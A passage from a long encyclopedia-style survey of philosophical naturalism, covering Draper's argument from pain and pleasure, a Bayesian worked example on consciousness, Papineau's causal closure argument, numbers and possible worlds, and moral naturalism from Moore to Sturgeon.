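3. If theism is true, pain and pleasure differ from hearts and claws in an important way, because pain is bad in itself and pleasure is good in itself. A morally perfect God would allow pain only for a good moral reason, and we have little ground for expecting those reasons to match the needs of survival.
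4. In fact pain and pleasure mostly serve survival and reproduction. Much of the rest looks like the by-product of systems that evolved for that purpose.
5. So the facts about pain and pleasure are much more probable on the hypothesis of indifference than on theism.

The pain of a burn makes a child pull her hand out of the fire, but the pain of someone dying of bone cancer does not protect them. We would expect both kinds of pain if nerves that usually give useful warnings also fire when no warning can help. It is harder to see what moral purpose would produce the same pattern.

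Draper's conclusion is only about likelihoods. It supports the claim that theism is probably false only if theism was not much more probable than naturalism to begin with and the rest of the evidence does not strongly favour theism.

Critics have concentrated on the likelihoods. In *Theism, The Hypothesis of Indifference, and the Biological Role of Pain*, Howard-Snyder (1994) examines each of Draper's arguments for step 5 and concludes that they all fail. A theist can say that God had a good reason to create animals that look after themselves in an orderly world, and that such animals need pain to warn them. This makes useful pain less surprising, but it does much less to explain the pain of the cancer patient, unless God also had a reason to let pain continue after it stopped being useful as a warning.

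Other theists say that we cannot judge what God would do. This view, called sceptical theism, blocks step 3, because we cannot say that the facts about pain are less probable on theism than on indifference if we cannot tell how probable they are on theism. But it also makes it harder to argue for God from evidence. If we know too little about God's reasons to expect less pain, it is hard to see how we know enough to expect a universe with life or consciousness in it.

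Plantinga questioned whether the argument's conclusion matters even if it is correct, since a person might have other grounds for believing in God that the argument does not affect. According to a summary at Internet Infidels, Draper replies that Plantinga has not shown that most theists' beliefs escape the threat, and that the argument could be significant even if they did.

The argument is also limited because the hypothesis of indifference is not the same as naturalism. It would also be true if a god had made the world and then taken no interest in its inhabitants. Pain and pleasure therefore favour naturalism over theism, but not over belief in an indifferent creator. Draper uses this point in his encyclopedia entry, where he describes "aesthetic deism", the view that an all-powerful and all-knowing creator cares more about a good story than about its characters' welfare. He thinks this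 view has the same prior probability as theism because it is almost as specific, but it leads us to expect a mixture of good and evil.

In *Atheism and the Problem of Evil*, Draper (2025) compares theism with two rivals. He argues that a form of deism is no less plausible than theism before the evidence is considered, and fits the evidence much better. He also argues that a naturalistic hypothesis he calls anaxiarchism is initially much more plausible than theism and fits the evidence at least as well.

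### An argument from consciousness

The 1989 argument assumes that some living things have feelings, and concerns only how their pains and pleasures are distributed. Theists can reply that the existence of feelings is itself evidence for theism. If theism is true, a mind existed before anything else, and a good God would have reason to create other minds to love and be loved by. If source physicalism is true, the world began without any experience, and nothing in our idea of particles and forces would lead us to expect any arrangement of them to produce it.

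Moreland argues in *Consciousness and the Existence of God* that the only serious alternative to a theistic explanation of consciousness is a reductive physicalism too extreme to believe. Draper grants the weaker claim that the existence of consciousness seems more probable on theism than on source physicalism.

He replies that theists have left out part of the evidence. We know that consciousness exists, and also that it depends to a very high degree on events in the brain. Anaesthetics remove it, and damage to particular brain areas can change a person's character or destroy the ability to recognise faces. Given that consciousness exists, source physicalists should expect this dependence. On theism, at least one mind, God's, depends on nothing physical, so it would not have been surprising if our minds had depended less on our brains than they do.

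Draper calls this mistake the fallacy of understated evidence and thinks it is common. For example, he thinks that even if fine-tuning favours theism, theism makes it surprising that a universe tuned for life is not teeming with intelligent beings.

A theist might answer that God wanted creatures who live in a shared physical world and can help or harm one another, and that such creatures need bodies. But having a body does not obviously require having a character that a small stroke can change. If the theist adds that God wanted this too, theism becomes more specific and its prior probability falls. So Draper's reply weakens the argument from consciousness, though nobody has a good way of measuring by how much.

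### A worked example

How strongly consciousness counts against naturalism depends partly on how we define naturalism. The following numbers are invented to show how the calculation works. Let E be the fact that there is conscious experience. Suppose that theism and a broad naturalism are the only possibilities, and that each starts with a probability of 0.5.

Broad naturalism has two versions. On the reductive version, experience is nothing more than physical processes. On the other, experience is a basic feature of the world that obeys its own laws, as Chalmers thinks. Suppose the reductive version has 60% of broad naturalism's probability and the other version has 40%. E has a probability of 0.1 on the reductive version and 0.8 on both the other version and theism.

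Each hypothesis's new probability is its prior times its likelihood, divided by 0.59, the sum of the three products.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of E | Prior × probability of E | After E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theism | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Reductive naturalism | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Naturalism with basic consciousness | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.27 |

Broad naturalism falls from 0.50 to about 0.32, the sum of the last two rows. If "naturalism" means only the reductive version, it falls from 0.30 to about 0.05. The same evidence therefore lowers the probability of naturalism by about a third or by about five sixths, depending on the definition. Theism ends at about 0.68 in both cases, because the definition only determines which rows count as naturalism.

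The probability of the version with basic consciousness has risen from 0.20 to 0.27, so the same evidence counts against one version of naturalism and in favour of another. A philosopher who says that consciousness has refuted naturalism may agree on every figure in the table with one who says that naturalism can accommodate it.

The table also shows the disadvantage of each definition. Broad naturalism starts with a probability of 0.50, but the probability it gives E is the weighted average of its two versions, (0.6 × 0.1) + (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.38. The version with basic consciousness gives E a probability of 0.8, but it starts at only 0.20. A narrower hypothesis usually makes more definite predictions but starts with a lower probability, because there are more ways for it to be false. Naturalists cannot claim both the 0.50 and the 0.8, because that would mean switching definitions halfway through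 the calculation, and E would then make no difference.

Theists face the same restriction. Their 0.8 is also an average over different versions of theism, in which God wants embodied creatures, prefers angels or wants no company. A theist who adopts only the version that best fits the evidence has to give up the prior probability of the others.

Draper's reply about the brain can be added to the same table. Let F be the fact that consciousness depends on the brain in great detail. Suppose that, given E, F has a probability of 1 on the reductive version, 0.8 on the version with basic consciousness and 0.4 on theism. Theism then falls back to 0.50 and broad naturalism rises back to 0.50, so F cancels the effect of E on both. The reductive version recovers only to about 0.09, even though F was most probable on it, because E had already lowered its probability so much.

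Reductive physicalists will dispute the 0.1. On their view experience is a kind of brain process, so creatures with brains like ours must have experience, and E is no more surprising than the evolution of complicated animals. Their opponents may reply that the experience we know about could not be a physical process. But if that is the evidence, its probability on the reductive version of naturalism is zero. So the two sides mostly disagree about how to describe the evidence, which Bayes' theorem cannot settle.

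The 60/40 split also affects the probability of theism, unlike the choice of a label. Moreland claims that reductive physicalism is the only real alternative to theism, which amounts to giving the version with basic consciousness almost no weight. If all of naturalism's 0.5 went to the reductive version, E would reduce naturalism to about 0.11 and raise theism to about 0.89. That shift needs an argument, and naturalists sometimes supply one themselves. Papineau thinks that physics leaves no room for basic mental causes, and naturalists who agree with him have to put most of their probability on the version that consciousness counts against most.

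## Papineau's argument from the causal closure of physics

Papineau argues that scientists have found out what kinds of things can move matter, that their findings leave no room for basic mental causes, and that we should therefore believe the mind is physical. Tyler Burge, a philosopher of mind whom Papineau quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Naturalism*, doubted that science gives materialism much support. He wrote in 1993 that attempts to fit the mind into a naturalistic picture had more in common with "political or religious ideology" than with careful philosophy.

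The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Mental events have physical effects.
2. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
3. The physical effects of mental events do not routinely have two separate sufficient causes.
4. So mental events are identical to physical events or consist of them.

Suppose Ann wants a taxi and raises her arm. Her desire made the arm go up, but events in her brain, nerves and muscles were also enough to raise it. If her desire were something separate, the movement would have two complete causes, and so would everything else she does on purpose. Papineau concludes that her desire is one of those brain events or consists of them. He reasons the same way about hurricanes, burrowing animals and anything else that has physical effects.

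Premise 2 is causal closure, which Papineau (2005) states more exactly in *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*: if a physical effect has a sufficient immediate cause, it has a sufficient immediate physical cause. "Sufficient" means that the physical cause needs no help from anything non-physical, and "immediate" means that it does not work by way of anything non-physical. The "if" allows for random quantum events, which have no sufficient cause. Other sciences, such as biology and psychology, are not closed, since a meteorite helped to kill off the dinosaurs and a loud noise can interrupt a train of thought. Closure does not imply that everything is physical, because spirits that never affect matter could exist without violating it.

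Hempel's dilemma threatens this premise too. Papineau usually answers with the via negativa, which he extends to exclude the fundamentally biological as well as the mental. He also offers two narrower definitions, on which "physical" means either microscopic or of the same general kind as the things physicists now recognise, found throughout space and time and open to simple mathematical description. Steward (1996), in *Papineau's physicalism*, recalls that Papineau planned to call his 1993 book *Philosophical Physicalism* but chose *Philosophical Naturalism* partly because he did not want to seem committed to the categories of current physics.

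### Four stages in the history of physics

Papineau answers charges like Burge's with a history of what physicists have thought can move matter. The mechanical philosophers of the early seventeenth century believed that a piece of matter changes its speed or direction only when another piece hits it, which would prevent an immaterial mind from moving matter. Descartes nevertheless thought that minds move bodies. His conservation law did not by itself rule this out, because it required only that the total of mass times speed stay constant, regardless of direction. A particle with a mass of 2 and a speed of 3 contributes 6 to the total whichever way it travels, so a mind could change the direction of particles in the brain without breaking the law.

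Leibniz pointed out that Descartes's law was wrong. Colliding bodies conserve momentum, which depends on direction, and in Leibniz's physics they also conserve kinetic energy, the energy of movement. These laws left no room for a mind to steer particles. Leibniz accepted closure but denied premise 1, so he did not conclude that the mind is physical. He thought that minds and bodies never affect each other, and that God arranged for them to run in step.

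Newton's physics replaced this system at the end of the century. It allowed forces to act without contact, as gravity does, and set no limit on how many kinds of force there are. Newton's followers believed in magnetic and chemical forces, vital forces in living things, and mental forces in creatures with minds. Nothing in the theory prevented a mental force from arising spontaneously, so a dualist could accept all of physics and still believe that decisions move matter.

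By the middle of the nineteenth century, physicists had concluded that all forces conserve the sum of kinetic and potential (stored) energy. A ball loses kinetic energy as it rises and regains it as it falls. Mental forces could work in the same way, and many Victorians believed that the mind stores "nervous energy" and releases it in action. But such forces would have to obey strict laws, since otherwise nothing would ensure that they conserved energy. The conservation of energy therefore ruled out spontaneous mental forces but allowed lawful ones.

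In the twentieth century physiologists studied nerve cells in detail and found nothing that required forces beyond those that also act outside living bodies. By the 1950s most scientists no longer believed in special mental or vital forces, even lawful ones. Philosophers began to publish arguments for physicalism in the same decade, and Papineau thinks they relied on closure even when they did not mention it. J. J. C. Smart, for example, argued in 1959 that mental states distinct from brain states would play no part in explaining behaviour. This is true only if brain states are enough to explain behaviour.

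The history is a good answer to the charge that naturalists simply decided to exclude basic minds, since it would then be hard to explain why so many scientists accepted mental forces for so long and gave them up when they did. The Brains Blog's *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism* praises the 2001 essay in which Papineau told this story, but finds it quick and in places openly speculative. Burge also claimed that science does not deeply support materialism. The fourth and last stage of the history matters most to that claim, because it rests on physiologists' failure to find mental forces, while the third rests on a law of physics.

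### Minds without effects, and effects with two causes

Some philosophers accept closure and reject one of the other premises. Epiphenomenalists reject premise 1. Frank Jackson, before he became a physicalist, and Chalmers, in 1996, argued that brain processes cause experiences but that experiences have no physical effects. If so, the pain of a burn does not make anyone pull their hand away.

Papineau objects that we know of no other effects that are never causes, so general principles of theory choice count against epiphenomenalism. This is a modest objection, because anyone convinced that experience is unlike everything else in nature will not be surprised if its causal role is unusual too. Epiphenomenalists have more difficulty explaining how people can talk about their experiences. For example, if experiences have no physical effects, Chalmers's experiences did not help cause him to write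 a book about them.

Others, including D. H. Mellor, reject premise 3 and accept that some movements have both a mental and a physical cause, each sufficient. Other events can have two sufficient causes, as when a man is shot and struck by lightning at the same moment and either would have killed him. Papineau replies that such cases are rare coincidences, whereas if mental causes were separate from physical ones, two sufficient causes would occur every time anybody acted. Something would have to ensure that they always occur together, and he can think of no plausible mechanism.

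Dualists who think fixed laws connect each experience to a brain state, as Chalmers does, can suggest why the two always occur together. But the brain state would still be enough to move a person's arm, and it is unclear what the experience would add.

Most physicalists face a milder version of this problem. People with different brains, and perhaps androids, can all think about the square root of two, so having that thought is probably not the same as having any one brain property. Physicalists who accept this say that the mental property depends on physical properties that may differ from case to case. Jaegwon Kim objected that their view still gives each action two causes. They reply that the two are not separate, because a person's brain state could not possibly exist without the thought. Papineau finds this kind of double causation harmless, since it needs no mechanism to keep the two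 causes together.

Russellian monists accept all three premises and still treat experience as basic. They argue that physicists describe only what particles do, and that experience, or something like it, is what particles are in themselves. Experience then has effects because it is the inner nature of physical causes. Papineau leaves open whether this view is opposed to physicalism or a version of it. His argument does not exclude this view, so naturalists who accept closure can still give some probability to consciousness being basic.

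### Interactionists who reject closure

*Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* examines a common argument for closure that starts from the conservation of energy and similar laws. These laws alone do not establish closure. In 1925 C. D. Broad suggested that a mind might move energy around the brain without changing the total, and W. D. Hart later proposed a "psychic energy" that converts into physical energy. Papineau therefore relies on physiology as well as conservation.

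Quantum randomness does not by itself let the mind affect physical events without violating closure. According to the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, some events are random, so dualists might also suggest that the mind determines how they turn out. Papineau replies that quantum mechanics still fixes their chances. Suppose a molecule in one of Ann's neurons has a 50% chance of changing shape. If her decision raises the chance to 70%, the physical circumstances did not fix it, and closure is false. If the chance stays at 50%, her decision makes no difference. A mind might instead leave each event's chance alone and make many of them happen together, but quantum mechanics also gives the chances of combinations. Whether events in the brain have the chances physicists would calculate is a question for experiment.

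Few philosophers now think that a non-physical mind makes an independent difference to the body, but E. J. Lowe did. In *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* (2000), he argued that physicalists cannot easily find a version of closure that is strong enough to support their conclusion and weak enough to fit the evidence. "No physical effect has a non-physical cause" is too strong, because it simply denies what interactionists believe. Papineau's 1998 version, "All physical effects have sufficient physical causes", is too weak. Suppose a brain event causes a non-physical decision, which then causes an arm to rise. The brain event is sufficient for the movement, and the decision is also a cause. The movement does not have two separate causes, because the brain event works through the decision. In this case, all three premises are true but the conclusion is false.

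The word "immediate" in Papineau's 2005 version rules this out, but Lowe also objected that stronger versions go beyond the evidence. Suppose that physiologists find a sufficient physical cause 100 milliseconds before a movement. A version that requires one at every moment until the movement implies another at 90 milliseconds, even if nobody has looked for it. Scientists often generalise in this way, as when they assume that gravity acts on a planet between two observations. Lowe's objection is serious only if we have some reason to expect brains to be different.

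Lowe suggested how someone who looked only for physical causes could miss a mental one. If a gust of wind dislodges a slate that kills a man walking past, his death is a coincidence, but not if a jealous neighbour has set a tripwire. When physiologists trace a deliberate movement back through the brain, they find many apparently independent chains of events that converge on it. Lowe thought that a mental event might link these chains, as the tripwire links the man's steps to the slate. But if so, the physical state of the brain at that moment would not be enough to determine what the neurons did next, and sufficiently precise measurements should show them departing from the known laws. Papineau's case depends on physiologists' failure to find such departures.

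Lowe also made a stranger proposal, that a mental event might cause the fact that certain brain events cause a movement. He compared this to God's choosing which possible world should exist. If God chose a world with no first event, he would be responsible for the whole chain of causes without being a link in it. Lowe did not say how a human mind could do this. To avoid giving the mind power over the laws of nature, he suggested that some events might cause others without falling under any law.

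Montero and Papineau wrote in *Naturalism and Physicalism* (2015) that by the middle of the twentieth century physiologists had established that physical effects have physical causes "even in bodies and brains". Alin Cucu, a philosopher at Lausanne, replies in *Turning the Tables* that nobody has shown this for voluntary actions, by which he means movements that a person makes without any outside cue. In these movements, activity spreads from the basal ganglia, deep in the brain, through several areas of the cortex to the spinal cord and the muscles. Cucu knows of no research into what makes the first neurons in this sequence fire faster.

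He considers several physical explanations and rejects them all. Outside stimuli produce movement by a different route through the brain, and hormones are generally too slow. Cells that fire spontaneously fire too regularly, and he doubts that the brain contains any. Proteins in the neurons might change shape, but he finds no natural substance or random collision that would make them do so often enough. He infers that energy probably enters the neurons from outside the physical world. He denies that this would violate the laws of physics, because energy is conserved only if a system behaves the same way at all times, and a system might not do so if a mind disturbs it.

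The first part of this criticism is fair. If nobody has studied how voluntary actions begin, "established" is too strong. But nobody has measured any extra energy either, and Cucu infers it from the failure of explanations that are mostly his own. He is also wrong to doubt that the brain has spontaneously active cells. The dopamine neurons of the midbrain, which supply the basal ganglia, are a well-known example, although their regular firing would not by itself explain a decision.

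There may not be a first neuron. Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed in 2012 that the constant rise and fall of brain activity influences when a voluntary movement begins. Cucu answers that something must still explain the difference between a brain about to act and one that is not, and that the mind might cause the fluctuations. That is possible, but neurons constantly exciting one another could produce fluctuations without the mind. Cucu accepts that future research may find a complete physical explanation.

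### When the desire is the cause and the brain state is not

Physicalists have raised a different difficulty for closure. Suppose a pigeon pecks at a crimson tile but would peck at any red one. The cause of its pecking is that the tile is red, since crimson is too specific. Stephen Yablo and others conclude that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning just specific enough to produce it. Similarly, Ann would have raised her arm even if a slightly different pattern of neurons had made up her desire for a taxi, but not if she had had no such desire. So the desire, rather than the exact brain state, seems to have caused the movement.

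If that is right, the movement of Ann's arm has a mental cause and no physical cause, and closure is false. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article (revised 2020), Papineau warns that physicalists who accept such examples risk undermining their own position. He suggests replacing causal closure with closure under laws, or nomological closure. On this version, earlier physical events and the laws of physics determine every physical event, or its chances, whether or not the earlier events count as its causes. Ann's neurons still determine that her arm will rise, so a separate mental cause would still be one too many, as premise 3 says.

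Many philosophers of physics now think that fundamental physics contains laws but no causes, and Papineau has come to share this view. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, his 2013 paper "Causation is macroscopic but not irreducible" holds that causation exists only on a large scale, and that mental causes can therefore have a better claim to count as causes than the specific physical states that make them up. If there are no causes at the microscopic level, physicists cannot have discovered that every microscopic event has a physical cause. Nomological closure avoids this problem, because they can still have discovered that physical laws determine every such event or its chances. It also rules out Lowe's suggestion that some brain events cause others without any law.

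This weakens premise 3. More than one thing often determines an event by law, even if two separate causes seem too many for one movement. The state of the solar system on Monday and its state on Tuesday both determine where Mars will be on Friday. Dualists can also appeal to proportional causes. If fixed laws connect Ann's desire to the brain states that go with it, then without the desire she would not have had any of those brain states, and her arm would have stayed down. So the desire makes a difference even if it is not physical. Papineau can reply that physical laws would have been enough without the extra laws of experience, but this reply relies on simplicity as much as on physics.

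Physicalists may not need to concede that the desire has no physical equivalent. Papineau points out that the temperature of a gas is less specific than the movements of its molecules but is still physical, because it is the molecules' average kinetic energy. A desire might likewise be a general kind of brain state. Proportional causation would then show only that the physical cause is general.

Papineau's website lists a talk called "Physicalism without Causal Closure", which he gave in New York in March 2015. In Closer To Truth's *Five Questions with David Papineau* (2024), he said he was writing a book to show that the science of statistics holds the key to the nature of causation.

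### Numbers and possible worlds

Premise 1 is not true of everything people believe in. The number seven has no physical effects, so neither version of closure gives us a reason to think it is physical or unreal. Papineau accepts this and offers a different argument, about knowledge. We learn about the world through physical processes in our senses and brains. Numbers cannot affect those processes, so it is unclear how we could know anything about them.

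The argument assumes that we cannot know about things that have no connection with us. Tomorrow's sunrise has not affected us, but we know it will happen because the causes that produced past sunrises will also produce this one. Numbers have no causes in common with our beliefs, so someone who believes in numbers has to explain how we could know about them without such a connection.

Kurt Gödel arguably believed in a special faculty of mathematical intuition. Papineau thinks the same problem arises for this faculty. It would have to affect what mathematicians say and write, and these effects are physical, so the closure argument applies to it. And if the faculty is a physical process in the brain, it has no contact with numbers.

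Hilary Putnam, like Quine, argued for the existence of numbers from their role in our best scientific theories. Papineau classifies this as naturalism about method but not about what exists, since these numbers are outside space and time. Field replies that scientists could in principle state their theories without numbers, and that mathematics only makes it easier to reason from one physical claim to another.

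Field's critics doubt that every theory can be rewritten without numbers. Alan Baker's example is the periodical cicada, an insect that emerges every 13 or 17 years. Both numbers are prime, and biologists have suggested that this keeps cicadas away from predators with shorter cycles. A 12-year cicada would meet a four-year predator every time it emerged, while a 13-year cicada would meet it only once in 52 years. Baker thinks that this explanation depends on a fact about prime numbers. Field's defenders reply that biologists could give the explanation in terms of lengths of time alone. Mary Leng adds that if nobody manages to rewrite a theory without numbers, people may just not be ingenious enough.

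Crispin Wright has tried to show that we can know about numbers from logic and definitions. He starts from the principle that the number of forks equals the number of knives if and only if we can pair each fork with exactly one knife, and likewise for anything else we count. He derives all the basic laws of arithmetic from this principle, using a strong system of logic. If the principle is just a definition of "number", then arithmetic is true by definition and we need no contact with numbers to know it. Papineau doubts that a definition can establish that something exists. He also suggests that if numbers do nothing except make arithmetic true, Wright may not be a realist about them.

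Possible worlds raise similar questions. "Ann could have missed the taxi" seems to be true, and some philosophers take it to mean that in another possible world she, or someone very like her, misses it. That world would be outside our space and time and could not affect us, so it is hard to see how we could know about it. Some philosophers, such as Gideon Rosen, treat talk of possible worlds as a fiction, as Field does with numbers. Those who think the worlds are real have the same options as believers in numbers, and Papineau finds these options no more convincing here. But almost everyone agrees that arithmetic at least appears to be about numbers, while many deny that "could have" is about other worlds. If "Ann could have missed the taxi" is only about Ann, the driver and the traffic, there is no need to explain how we know about a world we can never reach.

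## Natural and non-natural facts in metaethics

Like numbers, moral facts raise the question of how we could know about something that affects nothing. People who reject naturalism in the philosophy of religion usually believe in God or something like God, but a person can reject it in metaethics without believing in any god. They need only think that cruelty is wrong and that its wrongness is a fact of its own kind, which no science could describe.

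In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), Matthew Lutz and James Lenman distinguish three views of what moral facts are. Moral naturalists hold that moral facts are natural facts that do not depend on anyone's beliefs or attitudes. Moral supernaturalists hold that they are facts about something supernatural, such as God's commands. Non-naturalists hold that they are neither. Other philosophers deny that there are any moral facts. Error theorists think that moral claims are meant to describe such facts but fail to, and expressivists think that "cruelty is wrong" expresses disapproval rather than reporting a fact.

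Moral naturalism combines two claims, that everything is natural and that there are moral facts. Someone who thinks that moral facts could not be natural has to give up one of them. Moore denied that everything is natural, while the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who thought that objective values would be too strange to exist, denied that there are moral facts. An argument that moral facts are not natural therefore refutes naturalism only if there are moral facts.

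### Moore's open question argument

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore compared goodness to the colour yellow. We can define a horse by listing its parts and how they fit together, but yellow has no parts, and nobody can explain it to someone who has never seen it. Physicists can identify the vibrations of light that go with yellow, but Moore thought these are not what we mean by the word. If someone asked him what good is, he would answer that "good is good, and that is the end of the matter".

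G. E. Moore accepted that all good things might share some other property, such as being pleasant, and thought that moral philosophers should look for such properties. He used the term "naturalistic fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that such a property is goodness itself. If goodness were the same thing as pleasure, "pleasure is good" would mean only that pleasure is pleasure.

Philosophers now usually state his argument like this:

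1. If two words mean the same, nobody who understands both can doubt that they apply to the same things. Anyone who understands "bachelor" and "unmarried" knows that bachelors are unmarried.
2. Someone can understand "pleasant" and "good" perfectly well and still reasonably ask whether a pleasant thing is good.
3. So "good" does not mean "pleasant".
4. The same is true of every other word for a natural property.
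5. So goodness is not a natural property.

Critics have attacked every premise. William Frankena objected in 1939 that step 2 assumes what the argument is meant to prove, because someone who sincerely believes that "good" means "pleasant" will not find the question open. Michael Ridge, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism*, suggests a more modest version, in which the question at least seems open to people who know how to use the words, and the simplest explanation is that it really is open.

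There are other explanations, however. People can use a word correctly without recognising its definition, just as native speakers follow grammatical rules they might not recognise on paper. Expressivists hold that calling something good expresses approval, so a person can admit that a thing is pleasant without having decided whether to approve of it. Step 4 also generalises from a few examples. Even if "good" has a correct definition, every other proposed definition will fail, so we should expect a long list of failures either way.

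The most influential objection is to step 5, which moves from the meanings of words to the nature of things. Chemists had to discover that water is H2O, because nobody could have worked it out by thinking about the word "water". The two terms differ in meaning but refer to the same stuff. Naturalists such as Richard Boyd and David Brink argue that goodness might likewise turn out to be a natural property, even though we could not learn this from a definition. Moore's question would then be open in the same way as "Is water H2O?" was open in 1700.

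Critics of this reply doubt that "good" works like "water". Kit Fine argues that being water and being H2O are connected by their natures, whereas nothing in the nature of pain requires it to be bad. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagine a distant planet where people use "good" much as we do, to guide and judge actions, but apply it to different things. If people there used "water" for a different liquid, we and they would be talking about different things. But if they called lying good whenever it increased happiness, and we did not, we would probably think they disagreed with us.

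Nicholas Sturgeon, a naturalist at Cornell, avoids Moore's open question. He thinks that goodness is a natural property and that "goodness" may be our only word for it. If someone asks which natural property it is, he can answer that it is goodness, which leaves Moore no second term to compare it with. But Sturgeon still has to explain what makes goodness natural.

### Wrongness under four definitions

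Ridge lists eight ways in which philosophers have distinguished natural from non-natural properties. The most important appeal to the sciences, to how we know about a property, or to its causes and effects. More recently, philosophers have appealed to a property's essence, meaning what it is to have that property. Suppose a bully beats up a smaller child for fun. Everyone agrees that the blows, the pain and the bully's enjoyment are natural. The question is whether the beating's wrongness is natural too.

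In *Naturalistic Ethics*, the second chapter of his book, Moore defined nature as the subject matter of the natural sciences and psychology. Pain is natural by this definition even if it is irreducible to anything physical, so Moore's definition can count more conscious states as natural than the via negativa does. Russ Shafer-Landau, a contemporary non-naturalist, also defines the natural by reference to the sciences. No science studies wrongness, so on this definition the wrongness of the beating is non-natural unless it is identical to something scientists do study, such as causing pain for pleasure. The definition faces Hempel's dilemma, and it does not explain why moral philosophy is not a science.

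Moore also tested whether a property was natural by asking whether it could exist in time by itself, without belonging to anything. C. D. Broad objected that the brownness and roundness of a penny could not exist that way, although they are obviously natural. Moore later gave up the test.

David Copp, a naturalist, defines natural properties by how we know about them. He counts a property as natural if experience is the only way to know synthetic claims (claims that are not true by definition) about which things have it. If a bully beats a child for fun, we can learn this from experience. But to conclude that the beating was wrong, we also need a principle, such as that it is wrong to hurt people for fun. If this principle is not true by definition and we can know it just by thinking about it, wrongness is non-natural. If we need experience to know it, wrongness may be natural.

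The word "synthetic" matters because Copp's test still allows someone to be a naturalist if she thinks that "wrong" simply means "causing needless pain", and so that the principle is a priori in the same way as "bachelors are unmarried". To refute moral naturalism on this definition, a non-naturalist would need a synthetic moral principle that we can know without experience. Copp thinks that evidence from experience can always count against synthetic moral principles. For example, we might learn that we find a principle obvious only because of an unusual upbringing.

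The causal definition counts wrongness as natural if it has effects. In the case of the beating, the question is whether its wrongness helped cause the onlookers' horror, or whether the blows and the child's cries were the whole cause. But God and spirits, if they exist, have effects too. Leary (2021), in *What is Non-Naturalism?*, reports Tristram McPherson's point that believers credit such beings with plagues and floods, and claim to know about them through revelation and testimony. A causal definition therefore has to exclude the supernatural separately.

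On Leary's own definition, a property is natural if its essence is ultimately built up from properties that scientists study. It does not need a complete definition in scientific terms. Wrongness, for example, is natural if part of what it is to be wrong is that hurting someone for fun is wrong, because its essence then includes a scientific sufficient condition. If its essence includes no such condition, wrongness is non-natural.

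Gideon Rosen asks instead what makes particular acts wrong. A joke may cause Roberto to smile, but his smile consists in the position of his facial muscles, so philosophers say that facts about those muscles "ground" the smile. For Rosen, the wrongness of the beating is non-natural if facts about pain and enjoyment do not fully ground it, perhaps because a basic moral principle is also needed. Leary objects that this definition does not fit Moore's view, since he wrote in 1942 that a thing's goodness always follows from its natural properties. She thinks Moore cared about what goodness is, not about what makes a thing good.

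In *Ground, Essence, and the Metaphysics of Metanormative Non-Naturalism*, McPherson and Plunkett argue that Rosen's and Leary's definitions of non-naturalism each either classify some intuitively naturalistic views as non-naturalist or give the wrong result in other parts of metaphysics. For instance, a definition of non-naturalism about ethics should not make the rules of chess non-natural. They suggest that non-naturalists should describe how dissimilar moral properties are to other properties, instead of what moral properties depend on.

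The definitions classify the views at either extreme in the same way but can classify those in between differently. The table applies the definitions to three accounts of wrongness.

| Account of wrongness | By science | By how we know it | By causes | By essence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is causing avoidable suffering, as people discovered from experience | Natural | Natural | Natural | Natural |
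| Natural facts wholly constitute it in each case, but we know moral principles by reflection | Non-natural | Non-natural | Disputed | Disputed |
| It is a basic property that has no effects, and we know about it by reflection | Non-natural | Non-natural | Non-natural | Non-natural |

Shafer-Landau's view in 2003 was close to the one in the middle row. He thought that natural facts fully constitute each moral fact, as clay constitutes a statue, but that we know moral principles by intuition and reflection. He called himself a non-naturalist, though some critics have argued that he is really a naturalist.

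### Whether moral facts explain anything

If natural facts are those with effects, evidence about moral facts has to come from what the moral facts explain. Gilbert Harman argued in 1977 that they explain nothing we observe. When a physicist sees a trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, she may believe that a proton has passed through it, and the best explanation of her belief includes the proton. But when an onlooker judges that a beating is wrong, we can explain her judgement by what she saw, her upbringing and her psychology. If we should believe in a property only when the best explanation of our observations mentions it, we have no reason to believe in wrongness.

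Sturgeon replied that people give good moral explanations all the time. Hitler's evil character explains why we believe he was evil, because it led him to do what he did, and we judge him by what he did. Sturgeon also thinks that the oppressiveness of slavery helps explain why the anti-slavery movement in the United States grew between the Revolution and the Civil War.

Harman's defenders can say that Hitler's hatred and ambition fully explain what he did, and that calling them evil adds nothing. But the same reasoning would rule out ordinary psychological explanations. Neurons move Ann's arm when she hails a taxi, yet most people think her desire for a taxi explains the movement. If a desire can consist of brain states and still explain what she does, an evil character can consist of hatred and ambition and still explain what Hitler did.

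This is a good defence of moral naturalism, because it depends on evil consisting of natural facts. It gives less support to the claim that evil exists, because an error theorist can accept the whole story about Hitler's hatred and the suffering he caused, and predict everything that Sturgeon predicts. The defence also doesn't help a non-naturalist who thinks that moral facts have no effects.

Copp gives a similar answer to a related argument about evolution. Natural selection probably made people approve of whatever helps a group cooperate, and this would explain their approval whether or not anything is really good. But Copp thinks that being good just is promoting cooperation. If so, people approve of those things because they are good.

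Geoffrey Sayre-McCord instead questions Harman's principle that we should believe only in properties that appear in the best explanations. "Best" is an evaluative word, and being a good explanation may not help to explain anything we observe. So by the principle's own standard, we might have no reason to follow it. Naturalists can reply that a good explanation is one with natural features, such as success in prediction, but they then have to show that being a good explanation is nothing more than having those features.

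### Whether anyone could know about non-natural facts

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Papineau raises the same difficulty for non-natural moral facts as for numbers. If causal closure is true, such facts do not affect our senses or brains, so it is hard to see how we could know about them. People who believe in these facts therefore need to explain how they know them, though the difficulty does not show that the facts do not exist. The traditional explanation is a faculty of moral intuition, which Papineau rejects for the same reasons he rejects a faculty of mathematical intuition.

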